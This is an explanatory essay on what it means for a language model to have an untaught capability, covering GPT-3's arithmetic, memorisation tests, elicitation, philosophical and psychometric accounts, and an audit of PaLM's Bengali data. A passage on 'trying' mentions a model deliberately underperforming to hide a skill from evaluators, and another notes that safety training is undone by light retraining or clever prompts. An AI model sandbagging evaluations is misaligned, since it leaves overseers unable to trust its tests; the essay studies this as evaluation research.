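# Whether a predictive model has a skill it was never trained for

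## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A predictive model is a computer system trained to predict the next piece of its data, such as the next word of a text or the next frame of a video. The best-known examples are language models, the systems behind chatbots. They can translate, do sums, play chess and find flaws in software, though nobody set out to teach them these things. Whether they really have those skills is disputed. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, describes one camp that takes success at a task as proof of the ability, and another that thinks no amount of success could prove it, since the successes might come from memorised text and something like a look-up table.

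The phrase "nobody taught it" is ambiguous, which matters because skills that nobody taught seem to favour the first camp. A model that was never taught to add can hardly be repeating what it was taught about adding. Knowing what training consists of helps explain the ambiguity.

### Predicting the next token

A program first splits a text into tokens, each a word or a fragment of a word. The model takes a run of tokens as input and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as a forecast of which comes next. The program then checks which token really did come next and computes the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token:

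loss = −log p(actual next token | the tokens before it)

With natural logarithms, a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, to make the loss on this text slightly smaller. This cycle repeats many times. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens, most of them from web pages.

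Suppose the text contains "23 + 34 =" and the next token is "57". A model that has learned only that a two-digit number tends to follow will spread its probability over 90 candidates, for a loss of about 4.5. If it has also learned that a 3 and a 4 in the units column go with a final 7, nine candidates remain and the loss falls to 2.2. If it can add the tens column too, one candidate remains and the loss is near 0. Each piece of arithmetic the model learns lowers the loss, so a training objective can reward addition even if it doesn't refer to arithmetic.

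Memorising the line "23 + 34 = 57" would lower the loss on that line as much as learning to add would. A large model could perhaps store the sums of all 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers below 100, but there are a million pairs below 1,000 and ten billion below 100,000. A rule for addition covers them all, including the pairs that never occur in the training text.

The reward for adding is also small and does not exactly match correctness. Brown and colleagues list among their method's limitations that the objective weights every token equally, so a correct sum counts no more than a correctly placed comma. And the loss measures fit to what people wrote, which is sometimes wrong. If one page in twenty gives a wrong answer to 23 + 34, a model gets the lowest average loss by assigning a probability of 0.95 to "57" and the remaining 0.05 to the wrong answers. The objective therefore gives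 a reason to expect some skill at addition, but only tests can show whether a particular model has acquired it.

### Arithmetic in GPT-3

Brown and colleagues ran such tests in 2020. They wrote ten small batteries of problems, each with 2,000 random instances, phrased as questions such as "What is 48 plus 76?" Only the exact answer counted. In the few-shot condition they placed fifty solved problems of the same kind ahead of the one to be answered; in the one-shot condition they gave a single solved problem, and in the zero-shot condition none. The weights stayed fixed throughout, so whatever the examples contributed, they contributed as input. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* gives these percentages of correct answers for the full-sized model:

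| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, up to 2 digits | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Subtraction, up to 2 digits | 58.0 | 86.4 | 98.9 |
| Addition, up to 3 digits | 34.2 | 65.5 | 80.4 |
| Subtraction, up to 3 digits | 48.3 | 78.7 | 94.2 |
| Addition, up to 4 digits | 4.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 |
| Subtraction, up to 4 digits | 7.5 | 14.0 | 26.8 |
| Addition, up to 5 digits | 0.7 | 3.5 | 9.3 |
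| Subtraction, up to 5 digits | 0.8 | 3.8 | 9.9 |
| Multiplication, up to 2 digits | 19.8 | 27.4 | 29.2 |
| Three one-digit numbers, two operations | 9.8 | 14.3 | 21.3 |

Smaller versions did far worse. The next largest version, with 13 billion weights, scored 55.5% on two-digit addition and 8.4% on three-digit addition, even with fifty examples.

To test whether GPT-3 was recalling memorized answers, Brown and colleagues searched its training data for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems, written either with a plus and an equals sign or with the word "plus". They found 17 of them (0.8%), and 2 of the 2,000 subtraction problems. They also noticed from its wrong answers that the model often failed to carry a 1, which they took as a sign that it was attempting the calculation.

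The search was narrow and would have missed sums set out in columns or with the two numbers reversed. Still, GPT-3 got about 1,600 of the 2,000 additions right. If it had memorised each of those sums whole, the search must have missed about 99% of them, which is hard to believe. The case against memorisation is weaker for two-digit addition, where GPT-3's score was perfect, because there are only 10,000 possible sums and the reported search did not cover them. The dropped carries are also weaker evidence than they seem. A model that had memorised the hundred single-digit sums and combined the results column by column would make the same mistake, although combining them is already a procedure of a sort.

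Some of GPT-3's answers look like recall. *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) describes a small case study in which GPT-3 correctly answered 12345678 + 87654321 with a row of nines. When the researchers removed the last digit of the second number, it gave a row of nines again, though the correct sum is 21111110. They guessed that the first sum appears often on the internet and the second does not. GPT-3 may recall some sums and work out others, in which case the claim "GPT-3 can add" should specify the range of numbers it covers.

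Newer models have surpassed these scores. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports between 98.5% and 100% on simple addition for four openly available models that had no fine-tuning for arithmetic. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about one-eightieth as many weights as GPT-3, reaches 98.3% on three-digit sums when given no examples. High accuracy doesn't show how a model gets its answers, and *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) found no single general rule for addition inside the base version of Gemma 2 2B.

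### Three senses of "never trained for"

People often cite GPT-3's ability to do sums as a skill that a model was never trained for. "Never trained for" has at least three meanings, and a skill can fit one of them without fitting another.

"Never trained for" can mean that the skill is not specified in the training objective. GPT-3's objective was only to predict the next token, so in this sense OpenAI never trained it to add, to spell, or to make verbs agree with their subjects. This definition is a poor way to pick out the remarkable cases, because every skill that prediction alone produces meets it.

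"Never trained for" can mean that the training data contain no examples of the skill. Whether that is true depends on what counts as an example. Most of the three-digit sums in OpenAI's test were apparently absent from the data, but other sums were certainly present, along with whatever textbooks and homework pages the web crawl collected. Brown and colleagues describe a spectrum. At one end, the training data contain demonstrations just like the test items. Further along, the data contain the same task in another format, and at the far end the model learns an entirely new skill from the prompt. They add that GPT-3's place on this spectrum may vary from task to task.

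"Never trained for" can also mean that the designers did not intend the skill. The evidence for this is what they planned, wrote and tested. For GPT-3's arithmetic, that evidence is mixed. OpenAI wanted a model that could pick up many tasks from a few examples, and it wrote arithmetic tests to check whether it had built one, but it reports no training step aimed specifically at arithmetic. A more recent case is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which is skilled at finding software flaws.

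Translation shows how far the senses can differ. OpenAI filtered the training data for GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, to leave only English. About ten megabytes of French remained, and the model could translate between French and English to some extent. It learned this from the data, even though translation was not part of the objective and the designers had tried to keep other languages out. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues deliberately included more text in other languages. Translation was still not part of the loss, but it would be odd to call the skill unintended.

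A task that Brown and colleagues invented for GPT-3 is at the other extreme. They inserted a random punctuation mark or space between the letters of a word, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", and asked GPT-3 for the original word. It restored 8.3% of the words with no examples and 67.2% with a hundred. They thought such puzzles were unlikely to occur in the training data, though they could not confirm it, and concluded that the model seemed to learn the task at test time, in which case it would have learned from the prompt.

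The relevant sense of "never trained for" depends on the question. If we suspect that a model is reciting, we need to know what was in its training data. Judging how well developers can foresee what they are building requires knowing what they intended, because a skill can surprise them even when the data contains many examples of it.

### Base models, prompts and elicitation

A base model has been trained only to predict the next token, so it continues whatever text it is given. Given a question, it may answer or write more questions, since lists of questions are also common on the web. Developers usually follow with post-training, in which they shape the model's behaviour through worked examples, human ratings or rewards for correct answers. Because post-training trains the model for many other things, the clearest evidence about untaught skills comes from base models. However, a skill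 that becomes visible after post-training may already have been present in the base model. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) compared base models with their chat versions and found that instruction tuning improved performance on tasks but barely changed the models' underlying grasp of language, as measured inside the models.

Prompting means giving a model text as input to get it to do something, without changing its weights. Zero-shot prompting gives only an instruction or question, and few-shot prompting puts some worked examples before it. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training, typically on thousands of examples of the task.

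A model's performance can depend heavily on the prompt. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, to add a number below 100 to a number up to 50. With no examples, it answered 1.6% of the questions correctly. Two solved examples raised that to 88.2%, and four to 91.4%. Two examples are too few to teach addition, so the weights probably already held most of what was needed, and the examples made clear which kind of continuation was wanted. Searching for conditions that bring out a skill is called elicitation. Besides changing the prompt, experimenters can draw many answers, let the model use tools, or train it a little more. The more of this they do, the harder it becomes to say that the skill was there beforehand.

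### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists have older terms, competence and performance, for the gap between 1.6% and 88.2%. Noam Chomsky drew the distinction in 1965. Competence is the underlying capacity, and performance is what a speaker shows of it on a given occasion, including slips caused by tiredness or distraction. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that comparisons between humans and machines should respect the same distinction. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, give the example of a child who fails a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs because she misunderstands the wording of the question. A language model may fail in a similar way because of the format of the prompt, the way the text splits into tokens, or a limit on the length of the answer.

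Performance and competence don't always go together. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, and one who knows the subject can panic in the exam and perform badly. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), which uses these two terms, objects that researchers studying language models nearly always worry about the first case and forget the second. GPT-3's row of nines is an example of the first case, and GPT-J's 1.6% is an example of the second.

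*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes treating the probabilities that a model assigns to strings of text as its competence, and its answers to prompts as its performance. To test addition this way, one would check whether the model gives "57" a higher probability than "58" after "23 + 34 =", instead of asking it "What is 23 plus 34?" The model then doesn't need to recognise a question as a question, but this is still a measurement under chosen conditions, and the model might do better under others. If the distinction between competence and performance allows any failure to count as mere performance, the claim that a model has a competence becomes impossible to refute. Whoever makes the claim therefore has to specify some conditions under which the model would succeed.

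### What depends on the answer

A decision to release a model may rest on a claim that it cannot do something, such as help with a cyberattack, so the question matters to developers and regulators. Brown and colleagues warned that misuse is hard to anticipate because it often means using a model for a purpose its makers did not intend. Their assessment of the threat from organised groups relied partly on analysts who had seen no convincing demonstration that language models were much better than existing methods of generating text. Such a judgement is reliable only if people have looked thoroughly for the ability. An evaluator who tested GPT-J's addition with no examples would have accurately reported a score of 1.6%, but anyone who downloaded the model could have got 88.2% by typing two solved sums above the question.

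## Philosophical and psychometric accounts of having a capability

With the same weights, GPT-J got 1.6% of its sums right with one prompt and 88.2% with another. Which figure bears on whether it can add depends on what "can" means for a model. Philosophers have studied that word since the early twentieth century, largely because of free will, since a person who could not have done otherwise seems not to have acted freely. Harding and Sharadin (2024) apply this work to machine learning in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, and *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) has since adopted their definition for planning tests. Psychologists who design exams have a separate tradition, which treats ability as a hidden quantity and a score as only an estimate of it, and which can lead to a different conclusion about GPT-J.

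### What an ability claim has to specify

Harding and Sharadin explain their terms with the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. To find out, we could show him vases of both kinds and compare his verdicts with the known answers. Each vase is a query, and agreement with the known answer is the success condition. They call choosing the queries and the success condition operationalising the ability. If the ability is adding two-digit numbers, a query is a pair such as (23, 34), and the model succeeds if it outputs the sum.

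A test can measure the wrong thing. If Kevin is tested only on Yuan dynasty vases, his results are weak evidence of his ability with Ming ones, unless the two kinds are much alike. Psychologists call the fit between a test and the ability its users want to measure construct validity. One sign of a good fit is agreement with other tests of the same ability. Another is resemblance to real use. If a model will mostly judge reviews of romantic comedies, its test should contain plenty of them. Harding and Sharadin refuse to define a capability as a high score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, because benchmarks usually measure something slightly different from what people want to know. Most capabilities, such as organising one particular person's calendar, have no benchmark.

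A claim about an ability must also specify what has the ability. Harding and Sharadin define the model as only the function that takes a list of tokens and gives every token in the vocabulary a score. They treat the program that splits text into tokens, the rule that picks a token from the scores, any hidden instructions and any filters as background conditions, like the light in Kevin's room or the time he gets with each vase. They admit that this division is largely a convention, and suggest that whatever stays fixed in every test of a model may as well count as part of it. The prompt is also a background condition. The pair (23, 34) is the query, and "What is 23 + 34?" is one of many inputs an experimenter could build from it. In these terms, GPT-J's two scores come from the same kind of query under different background conditions.

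### Why reliable success is not enough

Harding and Sharadin use the name UNIFORM for a program that ignores its input and picks each token at random, with every token in its vocabulary equally likely. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and "57" is one of them, UNIFORM's next token after "What is 23 + 34?" has a 1 in 50,000 chance of being right. By chance, it could produce any text that a language model has produced. If one success were enough for an ability, UNIFORM would have every ability, but Harding and Sharadin think it has hardly any.

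They conclude that success must hold up across many queries. The chance that UNIFORM gets ten sums right in a row is about one in 10⁴⁷. Requiring reliability also guards against experimenters who pick the conditions after seeing the results. The random seed is one of the background conditions, and an experimenter who ran UNIFORM on a single sum with 100,000 different seeds would probably find one that gave the right answer. How much reliability to require depends on the skill. For example, a single instance of hate speech may be a concern.

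Harding and Sharadin also require an account to separate competence from performance, so that Kevin does not lose his ability when someone dims the lights. A simple definition meets both requirements. They call it the orthodox account and think that most practitioners rely on it:

A model can do X if and only if there are some background conditions in which it reliably does X across the queries.

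By this definition, GPT-J can add numbers in the range Razeghi and colleagues tested, if 88.2% counts as reliable. Its failure without examples does not matter, because the definition requires only that it succeed under some conditions.

They object that the orthodox account counts coincidental success as having a capability. Kevin might sort every vase correctly because he has memorised their labels, or because he is sorting by condition and the fakes in this collection happen to be the battered ones. Similarly, a model might answer "57" to the prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?", or happen to output 57 when the instruction is instead to give a random number between 50 and 60. Both answers are correct, but neither is evidence that the model can add.

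The orthodox account needs some restriction on how a model succeeds, beyond requiring that it succeed reliably. A defender could reply that these prompts already fail on reliability, since a model that always outputs 57 gets 24 + 34 wrong. But Harding and Sharadin let a prompting strategy be any function from queries to inputs, and one such function writes the right answer into each prompt. The experimenter asks for 57 before the question about 23 + 34, for 58 before the question about 24 + 34, and so on. A model that can only copy would then get every sum right, and the orthodox account would credit it with addition.

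A model can do well on a real test without having the skill the test is meant to measure. Harding and Sharadin cite work from 2019 on BERT, an early Google language model that seemed good at judging whether one statement follows from another. Much of its success came from shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and it did worse on examples that researchers built to defeat those shortcuts. Harding and Sharadin also cite a finding that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect questions.

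### The conditional analysis and its test

Philosophers have long been tempted to say that a person can do something if she would do it if she tried. Harding and Sharadin adapt this conditional analysis to models:

A model can do X if and only if there are background conditions under which, reliably across the queries, it succeeds at X if the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at X.

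This account adds only the if-clause, called "trying" for convenience, to the orthodox account. Trying does not guarantee success, because an output can be directed at addition and still be wrong.

To find out what an output is directed at, they ask what would have happened if the input had been different. Their behavioural test has two conditions. The output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to X, and it should stay the same when the input changes in a way that doesn't. For 23 + 34, we can first change a number, to 24 + 34, and then go back and change only the wording, to "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" Here are the outputs to expect from models doing four different things:

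| What the model is doing | 23 + 34 | 24 + 34 | "the sum of 23 and 34" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | 57 | 58 | 57 |
| Obeying "output 57" | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| Obeying "output a random number between 50 and 60" | 57, by luck | any from 50 to 60 | any from 50 to 60 |
| Multiplying | 782 | 816 | 782 |

Harding and Sharadin discuss the model that obeys "output 57", which fails when the number changes, and the model that picks at random, which fails when the wording changes. They mention multiplication only as a rival explanation, but it shows that the two conditions are too weak if we take them literally. A model that multiplies responds to the numbers and ignores the wording, so it meets both. To distinguish it from a model that adds but makes mistakes, we have to check which explanation predicts the outputs better. That is easy here because 782 is exactly 23 × 34.

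Under the first condition, a change matters only if it changes the right answer. Changing 23 + 34 to 24 + 33 alters both numbers, but a model that adds should still answer 57.

Harding and Sharadin turn the definition into a procedure. The evaluator runs many queries under several sets of background conditions, discards the outputs that aren't attempts at X, and measures how often the rest succeed. This could easily be abused. If a model gets 40 out of 100 sums right and the evaluator decides that the 60 failures were not attempts, the model has a perfect record. To prevent this, they want the evaluator to fix the test for attempts in advance, and they advise caution when a model attempts X on only a narrow range of queries.

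The procedure gives a more detailed reading of GPT-J's scores than the orthodox account. Harding and Sharadin suggest that worked examples in a prompt mainly get a model to try the task, whereas asking it to write out its reasoning raises its chance of success when it tries. If that is right, many of GPT-J's failures without examples were not attempts at addition. One could check whether the wrong answers were numbers and whether they changed with the numbers in the question.

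### What "best explained" leaves open

Sometimes several explanations fit a model's behaviour, so people can agree about its outputs and still disagree about which explanation is better. For example, a model might add each column correctly but never carry. It would get 23 + 34 right but answer 52 instead of 62 to 27 + 35. On random two-digit sums it would score about 55%, because 55 of the 100 possible pairs of final digits need no carry. One explanation is that the model tries to add and fails whenever there is a carry, in which case it can add numbers that need no carrying. Another is that it never tries to add, and instead tries to do a different operation, column-by-column addition without carrying, which happens to give the same answer as ordinary addition on about 55% of the sums.

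Harding and Sharadin acknowledge several limits of behavioural tests. Such tests can't separate two abilities that produce the same behaviour in all conditions, as may be true of "genuine" understanding of language and mere sensitivity to which words occur together. For some skills, such as translation, a test can't easily vary irrelevant details, because almost any change to a sentence may change its correct translation. It is also unclear how far an evaluator must reword a question before memorisation stops being a plausible explanation for a correct answer. When behavioural evidence is inconclusive, they propose examining the model's internal representations and intervening on them.

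The word "trying" is less of a problem than it seems. The definition does not mention desires or intentions, and Harding and Sharadin take no position on whether models are agents. People naturally talk about what an enzyme or the human visual system can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) reserves "ability" for agents and attributes dispositions to objects, such as a glass's disposition to break. But replacing abilities with dispositions would not remove the difficulties. Vetter and Jaster, in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (2017), find that the view of an ability as a disposition to succeed when trying shares some of the problems of the conditional analysis.

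"Trying" therefore seems harmless as shorthand for the explanation clause, but it is more likely to mislead when a model fails. "It didn't try" suggests a motive, such as hiding a skill from the evaluator, and the behavioural test doesn't measure motives. A model that misread the question, a model that had learned to refuse and a model that was deliberately underperforming might all give outputs that are not directed at the task. "Propensity" is a more neutral word. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. The two are worth measuring separately, because *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) predicted performance better from both together than from capabilities alone.

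### Abilities that never show

If a company puts a perfect filter on a model's output, no harmful text ever reaches a user. Harding and Sharadin hold that the model keeps its general ability to produce such text but lacks the ability as deployed. Philosophers call an ability like this masked. Similarly, a trained tennis player who has served many times keeps her general ability to serve when she is far from any court, but she can't serve there. The combined system of model and filter lacks the harmful ability altogether. An evaluator therefore has to say whether a claim is about the model or the combined system, because someone who stole the weights would get the model without the filter.

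Training can act much like a filter. Developers often train a model on human ratings so that it declines to write hate speech. This reduces how often the model tries to write it, but Harding and Sharadin doubt that it usually removes the ability, since the training changes the model only slightly, a little further training easily undoes it, and clever prompts get around it.

A difficulty arises if the training works perfectly and no prompt gets the model to try. They think we would then want to say that it had lost the ability. Yet it may still be true that the model would produce hate speech if it tried, in which case the conditional analysis counts it as able. The philosopher Keith Lehrer raised this objection in 1968, using the example of a man with a pathological aversion to red sweets. He would succeed in taking one if he tried, but he cannot bring himself to try, so it seems wrong to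 say that he can take one.

Harding and Sharadin mention a possible repair, which requires that some action be practically available to the model such that, if it tried that action, it would typically end up doing X. For a language model, they suggest measuring an action's availability by the probability of the outputs that would count as performing it. This gives a sensible answer for the perfectly trained model, but somebody has to decide how improbable an action can be and still count as available. A model might begin a harmful answer once in ten tries or once in a billion, and any cutoff makes what the model can do depend partly on what it tends to do.

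The conditional in the definition has to be about what would happen if the model did try. In elementary logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false, so on that reading anything that never tries, including UNIFORM, would have every ability. Harding and Sharadin are unsure whether the question of what would happen has a definite answer when "trying" means so little. Light further training might provide evidence, but on their view it produces a new model, so the evidence about the original is indirect.

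Two models could refuse every harmful request and give the same output to every prompt, even though training erased the relevant knowledge from one and left it intact but unused in the other. We could distinguish them only by examining their internals.

### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argued that whether a system is intelligent depends on how it works internally, even when its behaviour is perfect. He was criticising a definition of intelligence based on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. He first strengthened the definition, because a machine could pass one test by luck, and an intelligent being could fail because it was paralysed or pretending to be stupid. The revised definition was that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any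 sequence of remarks.

He then described a machine that meets it. Programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the judge replies, it searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. Block concluded that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", since all the intelligence it shows belongs to the programmers. Whether behaviour is intelligent therefore depends partly on the process that produces it.

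No one could build Block's machine. He calculated that a conversation of 100 sentences, each chosen from 10¹⁵ meaningful ones, would allow 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that a definition must cover every possible case, so a merely conceivable machine is enough to refute it. If the defender adds that an intelligent system must avoid such enormous searches, the definition then includes a condition on the internal process, which Block wanted to show it needs.

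*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, disputes the diagnosis. It maintains that the machine's linguistic behaviour is enough to show that it lacks intelligence, without appeal to its inner process.

Block denied that the machine was intelligent but granted that it had the capacity to respond sensibly, so his argument counts less against behavioural accounts of capability than against behavioural accounts of intelligence. Harding and Sharadin make a similar point about Kevin. If he had memorised every Ming vase, it would be fair to say that he could detect forgeries. His memory is a problem only when it covers the vases in the test but not the rest. Likewise, a model with a complete table of two-digit sums could add two-digit numbers, in the sense that you could rely on it to do so, though most people would hesitate to say that it understood addition.

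*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. One looks up the distance in a table of observations and gets 83% of a test right. The other calculates it from Newton's laws, ignoring air resistance, and gets 76%. Someone who thinks understanding consists of performance will prefer the table, but someone who thinks performance is only evidence of understanding can prefer the equation because of what the system has inside. Only the equation gives an answer for a time that isn't in the table, so even an account based only on behaviour can favour the equation, as long as it counts behaviour on new cases.

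An addition table covering every pair of numbers of up to twenty digits would need 10⁴⁰ entries, more than any computer could hold, so a model that reliably adds randomly chosen twenty-digit numbers must be using some kind of procedure. Block's machine is a good objection to a definition, but a real model has limited memory, so its behaviour is much better evidence about its inner process than the thought experiment suggests. Behaviour is weaker evidence when a skill has few possible questions or when most of them are already answered on the web.

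### Capability as a quantity inferred from scores

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that anyone who reports a test score as a capability has already assumed a theory of capability, usually without stating it. Most evaluators assume classical test theory, which psychologists developed in the early twentieth century:

observed score = true score + random error

The errors average out to zero and don't depend on the true score. So in practice, a model's estimated ability is the share of questions it gets right, with every question counting equally.

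Item response theory, which lies behind many modern standardised tests, lets questions count differently. In its common form with a single ability, the probability that a model gets question i right is

P(correct on i) = σ(aᵢθ − bᵢ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the model's ability, bᵢ is the question's difficulty, and aᵢ is its discrimination, meaning how strongly success on it depends on ability. GPT-3 answered 12345678 + 87654321 correctly, but this question may have low discrimination, since the model could have recalled the answer without adding.

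A small example shows how two models with equal accuracy can receive different estimates. Take a test of four questions, all with b = 0. Two have a discrimination of 1 and two have a discrimination of 3. Model A gets only the two high-discrimination questions right, and model B gets only the two low-discrimination questions right. Both score 50%. The usual estimate of θ is the value that makes the observed answers most probable, which is the value where the discriminations of the correctly answered questions add up to the total the theory predicts:

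sum of aᵢ over correct answers = 2σ(θ) + 6σ(3θ)

For A, the left side is 3 + 3 = 6, which gives θ ≈ 0.45. For B, it is 1 + 1 = 2, which gives θ ≈ −0.45. A therefore ranks well above B under this theory, although the two are equal under classical test theory.

Differences in difficulty alone would not have this effect. If all four questions had the same discrimination, each model's estimate would depend only on how many it got right, not on which ones. Difficulty matters when comparing results from different tests, whether for one model or several. Jo and Wilson found that one of the open Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba was equally accurate on a task about word categories and one about sarcasm, but had a higher estimated ability on the first because its questions were harder.

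Evaluators usually estimate the a and b values from the answers of many models, so one model's estimated ability depends partly on which others were tested. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* describes newer methods that avoid this dependence by rating each question's demands against a written rubric.

Jo and Wilson see a deeper problem in applying theories that psychologists developed for people to models. These theories treat mistakes as roughly random, but a model's mistakes shift systematically with the wording of the question, the sampling settings and the rest of the prompt. Jo and Wilson add terms for these shifts, but they then have to assume that the effects of wording average out to zero over all the natural ways of asking a question. Under this assumption, a model's capability is in effect its average performance across wordings.

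The psychometric approach averages performance over typical conditions, while the conditional analysis looks for the best conditions. If we treat GPT-J's prompts with zero, two and four examples as equally typical, its average score is about 60%, but its best is 91.4%. The average is more useful for predicting how a model will do for ordinary users, and the best score is more useful to someone worried about misuse.

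Other theories replace the single number with a list of skills. In a cognitive diagnostic model, the problem 3 + 4 − 1 requires both addition and subtraction. A test-taker with both skills will still sometimes slip, and one that lacks a skill will sometimes guess correctly, so each question gets a slip probability and a guess probability. This approach would suit a predictive model that can add single digits but can't carry. But the evaluator has to decide which skills each question needs, and that decision affects the result. Jo and Wilson's estimates of social reasoning in seven open models rose markedly when they analysed the same answers with world knowledge added as a separate skill that could explain some of the failures.

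The parameter θ may not be something inside the model that a good enough test would reveal. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reports that when researchers apply the usual statistical methods to benchmark scores, the main "capability" they find is often little more than a stand-in for the model's size. Kearns built an alternative in which size influences capabilities and capabilities influence scores, with some measurement error. It predicted scores on held-out benchmarks better than earlier methods based on size.

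On one account of construct validity, a test measures an ability only if the ability exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) considers this too strict for language models, because researchers have found internal mechanisms mainly for narrow behaviours, such as addition, and not for anything as broad as reasoning. An alternative is to ask only whether the evidence supports the conclusions people draw from a score, but that leaves unclear what the test measures. Freiesleben prefers the 1955 proposal by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl that an ability gets its meaning from its relations to particular tasks and to other abilities. For example, people who reason well tend to have good working memory. If a model's scores on reasoning tests did not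 fit such a pattern, we would have less reason to call what they measured reasoning. For a skill as specific as adding two numbers, researchers may be able to meet the stricter causal requirement.

### A skill that nobody taught

Harding and Sharadin's conditional analysis defines a capability by what a model with fixed weights would do, and doesn't mention training. A model that can add therefore has the same capability whether its developers trained it to add or were surprised to find that it could. The model's history matters only as evidence. If the training data contained none of the test sums, for example, the model can't have succeeded by having memorized them.

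Some philosophers think a system's history matters in its own right. Chen and colleagues discuss views on which a system understands something only if it has the right causal connection to it, so that it could understand strawberries only if its training somehow traced back to real ones. They imagine an AI therapist that has come to know a patient called Alex. Talking to a different Alex might have left it in the same internal state, yet we may want to say that it understands only the one it met. This is plausible for understanding a person but less so for the ability to add, since a system that arrived at a correct procedure by accident would get the same sums right.

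Block argued that the intelligence his machine displays belongs to its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, the credit goes to the programmer who thought of the pun and put it on the list. The developers of language models did not write out the answers, but the people whose text went into the training data may have. When a model copies an answer whole from a web page, the credit goes to whoever wrote the page. Block allowed that a machine with general methods of learning and problem-solving could have intelligence of its own, even though people had designed it. A model that works out a sum that was not in its training data is at least a better candidate for this than one that reproduces an answer from the data.

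Psychometric models normally have no term for how a model arrived at its answers, and this can distort their estimates. In the example with four questions, model A got the higher estimate because it was right on the two questions that depend most on ability. If those two questions and their answers had been in A's training data, A would have given the same answers and received the same estimate of 0.45, and nobody could have detected the problem from its four results.

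## What training-data audits show about skills said to be untaught

A model's training history is evidence of how it gets its answers, so a claim that nobody taught it a skill is worth checking against its training data. In April 2023, the correspondent Scott Pelley said on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that some AI systems were teaching themselves unexpected skills (CBS News, *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, 2023). His example was a Google program that had "adapted, on its own" after someone prompted it in Bengali, "which it was not trained to know". James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, added that with very little prompting "it can now translate all of Bengali".

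Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, replied on Twitter that Google had trained PaLM, a language model it announced in 2022, on Bengali. According to BuzzFeed News, Google's paper on PaLM lists Bengali as 0.026% of the training data. The data totaled 780 billion tokens, so if the percentage refers to tokens, PaLM trained on about 200 million tokens of Bengali, enough to fill hundreds of books. Mitchell argued that prompting such a model in Bengali simply leads it to use what it has already learned of the language.

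She assumes in her reply that the program was PaLM, but CBS never named it. BuzzFeed News identifies it as PaLM, while Analytics India Magazine's *Did Google Bard Really Learn Bengali On its Own?* and Asia News Network's *Google's AI apparently learned Bangla without any training* (2023) say it was Bard, the chatbot Google had built on PaLM. The broadcast clip showed questions in Bengali with answers in Bengali and English, which matches a demonstration of PaLM by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a year earlier. Google's spokesman also referred to PaLM when he answered the critics. The program was therefore probably PaLM, though Manyika may have had another model in mind.

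If Mitchell was right, the program's ability to read Bengali is no surprise, though its ability to connect Bengali with English might still be. Google's spokesman said that the company had trained PaLM to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali, but had not trained it to translate or answer questions. In his demonstration, Pichai (2022) gave PaLM two examples and then asked it in Bengali for the national song of Bangladesh. He said the correct answer was not that surprising, since one would expect Bengali text to contain it. PaLM also named pizza toppings popular in New York, which Bengali writers have less reason to discuss. He was impressed because PaLM "has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English", meaning sentences alongside their translations.

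### The translations in PaLM's data

Pichai's statement was wrong. A month after the broadcast, Briakou, Cherry and Foster published *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023), which counted the translations in PaLM's training data. They first ran a program that guesses each token's language, and kept the documents, or pieces of documents, that contained a run of English and a run of another language. Then they used a second model to turn every sentence into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for sentences that have the same meaning, whatever their language. They counted an English sentence and a foreign one as a translation pair if their numbers were close enough.

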